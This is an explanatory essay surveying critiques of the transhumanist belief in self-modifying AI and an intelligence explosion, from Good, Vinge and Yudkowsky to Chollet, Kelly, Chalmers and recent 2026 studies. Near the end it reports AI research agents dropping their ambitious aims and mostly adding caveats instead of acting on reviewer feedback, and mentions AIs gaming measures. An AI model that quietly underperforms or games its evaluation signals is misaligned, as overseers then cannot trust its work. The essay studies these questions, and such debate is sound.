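# Critiques of transhumanist beliefs about self-modifying AI and an intelligence explosion

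## What transhumanists expected of self-modifying AI

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence that leaves human ability far behind. People who expect one think it will come from feedback, in which an AI that is good at AI research helps make a better AI, which is even better at the research, and so on. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Transhumanists made it central to their view of the future in the 1990s, and critics have disputed it ever since. Some think the feedback cannot work, some think nobody has shown that it will, and some suspect that believers want it too much.

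Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, such as limits on lifespan and intelligence. Transhumanists have looked to drugs, genetic engineering, links between brains and computers, and the copying of whole minds into software. Superhuman AI is especially important to them because it might deliver everything else they hope for. For example, a machine that outthinks every biologist could presumably cure ageing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has probably done more than anyone to popularise these hopes. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects people to merge with AI and to extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

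### From Good to Bostrom

The argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

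Good's machine designs successors rather than rewriting itself. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that building it would take a better understanding of the human brain. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them all. His argument does not specify how fast the machines would improve. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument has a gap. A machine that is better at design than every human engineer can build something better than they could, but not necessarily something better than itself, and the improvements may not stay large from one generation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned the missing step into an explicit premise. Good was in favour of building the machine early because he thought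 human survival depended on it.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cites two famous contemporaries who expressed similar ideas. John von Neumann, in work published posthumously in 1966, described a critical level of complexity below which automata build only automata simpler than themselves, and above which each can build one more complex than itself, in a process that can become "explosive". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected rapid evolution once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, but found it hard to say how close that point was.

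Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His name for the expected break in history, the Singularity, stuck. It meant a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He described four possible routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", links with computers close enough to make people superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain.

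Vinge wrote of a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and asked what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman machine. He openly argued by analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He allowed that none of this might happen, in which case he thought hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the hardware.

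In the accounts so far, an engineer of some kind improved other machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would improve itself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished manuscript with the alternative title *The Art of Seed AIs*. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, claimed to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. According to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum he later founded, such a program might begin with minimal intelligence and rewrite itself to reach human level and beyond without human help. This differs greatly from Good's explosion, which starts only once a machine already beats everyone at everything. Yudkowsky's later wording was more careful. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a 2007 passage in which true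 recursive self-improvement appears only after the AI has reached significant general intelligence.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had concluded that a seed AI, able to rewrite the algorithm it was running on, would almost certainly take off fast, as Lermen recounts in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. The reasoning is that the AI would be both the designer and the thing being designed. For example, an AI that found its working memory too small for research could enlarge it, then continue the research with the larger memory.

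Kurzweil used the same name, the Singularity, for a rather different mechanism. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed how he reached the later date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He projected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, or a billion times that amount, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about the same figure. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and one year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil called that point the Singularity.

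Kurzweil's forecast is mostly about the price of hardware. It also involves feedback, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. But he holds that this feedback began long before transistors and doesn't need a self-rewriting program to start it. He expects sixteen years to pass between human-level AI and the Singularity, with people merging with the machines during that time. The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, held nearly the opposite view of the cause. Its staff suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight rather than cheaper chips, and they said they did not know when the explosion would come.

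Yudkowsky (2007) divided views of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The distinction matters when judging criticisms, because an objection to Kurzweil's projections of hardware progress may not affect Good's argument.

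Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, gave the idea its fullest statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, sets out Bostrom's three cases for how long a machine would take to get from about human level to radical superintelligence: decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, based on a simple growth model and the idea of a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He added that nobody could rule out a slow one.

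### One phrase, several meanings

Writers on both sides use four terms interchangeably, although they mean different things. The simplest is self-modification, in which an AI, or any other program, changes its own code, weights or surrounding software, whether or not this improves it. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite themselves to hide from detection software. Even a program that does improve itself may soon stop improving. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might, when run on its own code, become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, then have nothing left to gain after a few more.

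Recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at making improvements. Taken broadly, the term covers any feedback in which better AI helps to make still better AI, whether the AI rewrites itself or builds a successor, and with or without human involvement. If the feedback is strong enough, an intelligence explosion follows, and the singularity is the break in human history that the explosion would cause. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts the three in a causal chain, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. Mathematicians use "singularity" differently, for example to describe a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time. Kurzweil rejects that reading and calls his own use a metaphor, since exponential growth never reaches infinity.

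In a 2026 staff note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, found people using "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. Everyone means that what models can do feeds back into how models improve. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others use the phrase for any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback that produces super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

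These differences can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. If its engineers use the current model to write code for the next one, Karpathy can say that recursive self-improvement has arrived, while Favaro and Clark can say, as they did in June 2026, that "we are not there yet". Full autonomy does not determine the pace of progress either, because a system could build its successor unaided and each generation could still be harder to improve than the last. METR's researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

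Lermen also objects to the loose usage, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that understands its own workings and edits them directly. Today's models have no special insight into how they work, and an automated researcher might mostly curate data, tune settings and build better training environments, much as human researchers do. Lermen still expects this to speed up AI development substantially, but it doesn't lead as directly to a fast takeoff, because the loop is slower and the AI is often working on a system other than itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes the same distinction between "easy" and "hard" RSI. Much of the older argument for an intelligence explosion within days was about the hard kind, while most of the evidence from today's AI companies is about the easy kind.

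### What is under attack

With the vocabulary in order, the belief comes in three strengths:

1. The weak version: AI helps to improve AI.
2. The middle version: the feedback becomes self-sustaining, so that progress keeps speeding up without ever larger inputs of money, chips or people from outside.
3. The strong version: the feedback carries AI far past human ability within days to months.

The gap between the weak version and the middle one is easy to underestimate. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use, when its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as quickly. This is real feedback, but nobody would expect it to cause an explosion. Whether the feedback in AI research is similarly weak or strong enough to cause one depends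 on how large a share of the inputs AI itself supplies.

The best-known writers do not all hold the same version. Good is committed to at least the middle version, but he named no speed, so it would be unfair to attribute a timescale of days or months to him. Vinge thought the strong version likely, and Yudkowsky thought it likely once the AI could rewrite itself. Bostrom comes close to the strong version, though his "moderate" case includes years as well as months. Kurzweil does not hold it, since his timescale is sixteen years. Refuting the strong version therefore does not refute Kurzweil, and the use of AI to write code at AI companies so far supports only the weak version.

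Some critics argue that the belief is false because some obstacle, such as the rising difficulty of each further improvement, will stop the loop from running away. Others argue that it lacks support, an objection that can hold even if the belief turns out to be true. AI Impacts, for instance, could find no reason why the break should come when new hardware reaches a billion times human brainpower rather than in the early 2030s, when it first matches the human brain. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff insufficient but was careful not to call the conclusion false.

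The remaining charge is that people believe in an intelligence explosion for bad reasons, namely fear of death, a wish for salvation, self-importance or money. Critics who see the belief as religious can point to one of Yudkowsky's alternative titles for his 1998 manuscript, "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence", though he was presumably joking. Even if the charge is true, an explosion could still happen, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. But the believers' confidence would be poor evidence for one, which matters to anyone who was relying on their judgement.

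Many people who write about the risks of AI are not transhumanists and do not welcome the prospect of self-modifying AI, so the debate does not divide neatly into transhumanists and critics. METR's researchers study the feedback in AI self-improvement because they want to forecast how capable, and therefore how risky, future systems will be. Academic and corporate researchers planned a first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading AI conference in 2026 and expected more than 500 people. The AI researcher David Krueger told the magazine Foom that the work was "unconscionable".

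Some of the earliest criticism came from inside the movement. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who later debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, got 13 replies, and opened a two-week debate on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for transhumanists, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In a post from that debate, *Singularity*, he complained that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would grant was possible over a billion years, and had given no analysis to support the claim. Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropian movement, also objected to the timing. He challenged the step from human-level AI to superhuman AI as well, and Yudkowsky credited that challenge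 with prompting part of his own manuscript. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer whose 2005 book *More Than Human* argued for enhancing human bodies and minds, has since also argued against a rapid takeoff.

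## Conceptual objections to a machine that raises its own intelligence

Hanson and More wanted better arguments for the explosion. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that there could be none, because the idea rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later named. He tried to show that Chollet's arguments fail, but said he was not making the whole case for an explosion, so the explosion would remain unproved even if all his replies succeeded.

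Chollet first objected that believers imagine a "brain in jar" that engineers can keep making smarter regardless of its surroundings. In his view, intelligence comes from a brain, a body, an upbringing and an environment working together. He asked whether a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, since it is adapted to a body with hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. He also pointed to feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire human language. He argued that improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

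Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor Bostrom had claimed that a mind could solve problems without an environment. He accepted that any mind needs some experience to handle a particular problem, but argued that it doesn't necessarily need a lot, or need three decades rather than three days to collect it. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go. According to Scientific American, the program used no human games and learned by playing itself millions of times. Human masters learn from stronger players and records of old games, the kind of dependence on culture that Chollet had in mind, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without either.

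This is a good counterexample to the claim that a mind needs a human-like upbringing, but it is weaker evidence about research. Go has fixed rules, a computer can play a whole game very quickly, and the final position shows who won. Few scientific questions offer similar advantages. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and broader problems, though he allowed that someone might argue for one. Much of the later dispute has been about where such a line would fall.

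### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's boldest claim was that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, had established this. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. Take a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of scores, and consider every possible way of assigning scores to solutions. Let an algorithm test *m* different solutions, never the same one twice. If *f* is an assignment of scores, *a* is the algorithm and *d* is the series of scores it sees, then the sum

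Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every *a*. In other words, if all assignments count equally, no search algorithm does better on average than any other, including one that picks at random.

The theorem holds because, when every assignment is equally likely, the scores an algorithm has seen carry no information about the scores it hasn't. A program that has found a good solution therefore gains nothing by looking at similar ones, which are as likely to be terrible as excellent. But the theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no regularities to learn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called it trivial and said that citing it about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

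Yudkowsky worked through a simpler case, in which a program is shown a series of coin flips and has to give the probability that the next one is heads. If it assigns equal probability to every sequence of heads and tails, it can never learn from the flips. Even after a thousand heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of one half.

Laplace's rule of succession begins from a different assumption, that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is then

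(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

| Flips seen so far | Probability of heads if every sequence is equally likely | Probability of heads by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 heads | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 1/2 | 151/227, about 0.67 |
| 1,000 heads | 1/2 | 1001/1002, about 0.999 |

Laplace's rule also has no advantage when averaged over all possible sequences, as two coin flips show. There are four possible sequences, and the program that treats them all alike gives each a probability of 1/4. Laplace's rule gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each of the mixed sequences. It predicts lopsided sequences better and mixed ones worse, but the average probability it gives the four sequences is still 1/4.

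The trade is worthwhile because some coins are biased. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. A program that always answers 73% does slightly better with that coin but fails with one that lands heads 7% of the time. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule soon settles near 1/2 and loses very little.

In this sense Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed answer, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the sequence HTTHTTHTT keeps repeating, the rule's estimate settles at a 1/3 chance of heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts almost every flip. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction above both. It is a theoretical ideal that would learn any pattern a short program could generate, but no real computer can run it.

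Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem does not put the maximum at the human level. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not absolutely general. They can work on the Moon because physics is the same there, but they could not cope in a universe where past events did not help them predict future ones.

Chollet's claim still has defenders, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others (2026), questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise. Even if humans are not truly general, an intelligence explosion is no less likely, because an AI that specialised in AI research would be enough to start one.

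### Culture, tools and the pace of science

Chollet's stronger argument was that most human ability lies outside the brain. Someone born 10,000 years ago with a first-rate brain would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words, been unable to read, and met few intellectual challenges. Civilisation has made the difference since then, through books, mathematics, computers and other people. Chollet added that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he said that Einstein succeeded because his genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Chollet concluded in the essay that no single AI could build an AI better than itself, any more than a single person could, and that civilisation as a whole would have to do it.

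Yudkowsky thought that comparing people reveals little about how much minds can differ. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly select for it. He argued that everyone therefore has much the same mental machinery, and that Einstein's career does not show what a brain a hundred times larger could do. He pointed out that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and nobody concludes from this that humans can't. He also doubted that large groups think efficiently, citing Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against thousands of people coordinating online.

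The chimpanzee comparison proves less than Yudkowsky suggests. Chollet's prehistoric human had a modern brain but did not build rockets, so part of the gap between people and chimpanzees must come from accumulated culture. But chimpanzees raised among people don't catch up with them, so the brain matters too. And an AI doesn't have to start without that culture, as the prehistoric human did, because its developers train it on much of what people have written.

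The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two in a response on the blog *Windows on Theory*. He agreed with Chollet that people who change history seldom do it by intelligence alone, and cited the sad case of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough. This is probably the best reply to Chollet on this point, because it doesn't depend on superhuman genius. If civilisation solves the big problems, a computer that runs many more minds would add to civilisation's ability to solve them.

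The essay's last major argument was that feedback loops are common and rarely explode. Robots help manufacture better robots, money makes more money, and science produces technology that makes science faster. In each case, according to Chollet, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck. Science uses exponentially growing resources but makes only linear progress. On the podcast he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. By Chollet's account, the ratings stayed flat over time in every discipline, and he took this to mean that further progress in a field becomes exponentially harder.

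Chollet had written that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, gave a strong counterexample, the world economy. His response on science was weaker. He largely accepted that scientific progress had recently been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies and expected a single unified AI to avoid the problem. He offered no evidence for this. Barak disputed the linearity itself. He thought science was accelerating because its results feed back into it. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics has helped engineers build better computers, but he did not measure the effect.

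Even if Chollet is right about the history, successful AI research would produce more and better AI researchers, the input that he thinks has to grow exponentially. A discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, and training one takes decades whatever the field has found out. Whether the supply of AI researchers could grow quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty depends on quantities that the essay does not estimate.

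Chollet's point about bottlenecks therefore remains valid as a warning that AI helping to improve AI is not enough to show that progress will become self-sustaining. The claim in his title does not hold up. Barak, who found parts of the essay persuasive, specifically disagreed with the title.

### Chollet's later position

Chollet has kept his conclusion but changed much of the argument. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare two systems with each other and with humans. That fits badly with his earlier view that intelligence has meaning only relative to a specific problem. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he credits humans with "extreme generalization", the ability to handle situations they have never met with little or no new data. He writes that a neural network might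 need millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about the Moon in 2017.

Chollet's chapter criticises deep learning, describing a large language model as a store of memorised programs that fails when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. This view has become difficult to maintain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, although it still can't edit his videos. Chollet had partly conceded the point by 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison collected. He described his first puzzle test for AI, ARC-AGI-1, as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, and accepted that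 a system that passed it had some fluid intelligence.

Chollet disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he does not oppose research on machines that improve themselves. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that real intelligence is like building new roads rather than driving along existing ones. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, Ndea, is working on AI that improves through experience and speeds up science. He had already called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" on the podcast.

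Chollet's newest argument against an intelligence explosion is better than his earlier one from the no-free-lunch theorem because, unlike the earlier essay, it gives a reason why the gains from each improvement might shrink to almost nothing. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Alex Towell, quotes a 2026 post in which Chollet defines intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. On this view, raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and Towell takes Chollet to mean that human intelligence is already quite near that limit.

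Towell uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet. If the human mind is nearly optimal, it is nearly optimal for the problems that human ancestors faced, and other problems may have a different structure. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but the shape of a protein depends on thousands of parts that all affect one another. Scientists struggled for decades to predict protein shapes before DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded.

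A limit on learning efficiency does not limit speed, memory or the number of copies. Chollet replies that people can get most of these advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers. But as Towell says, a notebook that stores 500 variables does not help its owner consider them all together. It also doesn't make anyone think a thousand times faster. Barak's large, fast population of average minds could have the same conversion ratio as humans and still transform research.

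### Experiments that take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in *Thinkism* around 2008. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appeared on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and answered that "not much" would happen the next day. He was mocking a scenario in which such an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins by email, and uses them a few days later to start building nanotechnology.

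Kelly accepted that people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves and that it would accelerate science, but he rejected the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem, which he named "thinkism". Finding out how cells age requires experiments on cells, which take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against real processes, which run at their own speed.

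A reader answered that scientists now do many of their experiments on detailed digital models, so testing the model is a kind of thinking. AlphaFold supports both sides. It used computation to make great progress on a problem close to the one in Kelly's scenario, but it learned from protein structures that laboratory scientists had spent decades determining. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but he seems to have underestimated how much a machine could get out of existing data.

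His objection matters more in some fields than in others. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to divide, though a shortage of computing power may slow them. An AI could therefore become far more capable while medicine was still waiting for clinical trials. The charge of thinkism is a serious problem for transhumanists who expect a cure for ageing soon after the first superhuman machine, but it is a weaker objection to the intelligence explosion itself.

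### What improves, and how

In a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted, the writer Freddie deBoer described believers' plan as building a rudimentary AI and then telling it to improve itself, "without a clear story of how it would actually work". He thought this missing explanation was the most important part. If programmers knew how to write the instructions for self-improvement, he argued, they would already have solved the original problem of building an intelligent machine.

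Yudkowsky had conceded much of this by 2007, when he wrote that seed AI "is not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence", a line Nathan Lambert quotes in *Lossy self-improvement*. DeBoer's charge therefore applies to any plan to start from a very simple program, which LessWrong's definition of seed AI seems to permit, but not to Good's argument, which begins with a machine that already designs better than people do.

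Believers can also describe the mechanism in more detail than when deBoer was writing. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* starts from AI's ability to write short programs and builds up from there, with confidence levels for its claims and a list of doubts. Willison quotes an account Anthropic gave prospective investors, based on "compute multipliers", which are improvements that get the same result from less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, a company can train a model on 25 units of computing power instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Anthropic says that multipliers stack, so two fourfold ones would presumably give a factor of sixteen. It expects its model Claude to discover such multipliers "entirely by itself".

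This answers deBoer's question about what the machine would do. It doesn't show that the tenth multiplier will be as easy to find as the first, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to be optimistic.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He notes that today's AI agents are many copies of one trained model. They have improved at coding and mathematics partly because developers reward them in training for answers that a computer can check. Research also involves judgements that are harder for a computer to check, and progress in coding and mathematics need not improve these judgements. Salvaggio holds that every loop of self-improvement depends on some automatic signal replacing human judgement. He fears that a closed system without enough variety would produce more and more noise, like a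 microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes each AI as creating a better successor, so nothing has to stay the same from one generation to the next. Of the kinds of self-improvement described in *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, only the "hard" kind needs a continuing self, because the new version keeps the old one's memories and goals.

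Identity could still affect whether an AI would want to improve itself. The law professor Peter Salib suggested on the Lawfare podcast that if AIs learn to recognise the risks of self-improvement before they can carry it out, the danger would be somewhat lower than people usually think.

Salvaggio's point about the signal is harder to answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is his main evidence. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000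 unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and developers have released stronger models since. Salvaggio's explanation also fits poorly with how the agents handled feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents had a reasonably good signal, but instead of acting on it, they mostly added caveats and carried on.

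Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies that AI research has unusually good automatic signals of progress. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods invented for narrow purposes have often worked widely. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved useful for generating text and images. An AI that was good only at AI research might therefore produce successors that were good at many other things.

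One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a good measure before a machine can improve on it, and that turning vague aims into measures that AIs can't game is most of the work. Patel answered with a study, conducted with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially, and Patel thinks an automated researcher could do this work. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans at the leading companies were still choosing the research goals and validating the results.

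## Philosophers' arguments about runaway growth

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a numbered argument, so that anyone who disagreed would have to say which step was wrong. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the most careful attempt to do so. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that machines will get close to human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve nearly as quickly as believers expect.

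### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
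4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He was writing long before today's language models, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

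The second premise depends on people building the first AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning probably was extendible. Since developers have relied on machine learning, the second premise looks safer than it would if they had started by copying brains.

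The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that humans build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is somewhat greater than 1. If each machine can build another that is better by the same ratio, the *n*th machine is δⁿ times as intelligent as humans. At 10% per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers's argument rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in a system's intelligence brings a proportional gain in its ability to design other intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to get from AI+ to AI++.

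He also explains how it could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains come to about 21%, however many generations follow.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. He supposes that some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself, so that better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, and that enough of this ability brings more of another, such as scientific reasoning. If so, both abilities explode. This version avoids Chollet's objection that general intelligence does not exist, but someone still has to show that more of the first ability brings more of the second. Chalmers found that link more plausible for scientific reasoning than for happiness.

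The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. He complained on the website of IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises. The published paper does both, but its case for the proportionality thesis takes up only a few lines. Chalmers expects a 10% increase in intelligence to produce all sorts of breakthroughs, and his one example is Alan Turing. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

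### What his commentators missed

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published two special issues of responses to Chalmers. Awret (2012) summarises them in *Introduction*, and Chalmers answered them in a second article, also called *The Singularity*. By his count, about fifteen of the 26 commentaries endorsed a singularity or were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright.

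Few of the rejections troubled Chalmers. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without leaving it. Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural growth would eventually produce AI++ anyway. But IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and Chalmers pointed out that a gain of 90 points in 300 years is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

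Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, came closer to the argument's weak point when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to beat its creator by at least δ. This reply is logically correct, but it only moves the difficulty to the premise that the next machine in the sequence will appear, which is false if improvements shrink below δ. Chalmers accepted that people could question that premise.

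He also had a fallback argument, similar to Barak's reply to Chollet: even if machines could not be much cleverer than people, they could be faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. He thought the gap between such a being and humans would be at least as large as the gap between humans and dogs, even if it was smaller than the gap between humans and mice.

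A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. It defines a "superteacher" as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but almost nobody would accept it. Chalmers thought it probably fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains have limited capacity. AI design may differ in both respects, but that claim needs evidence, which the form of the argument does not provide.

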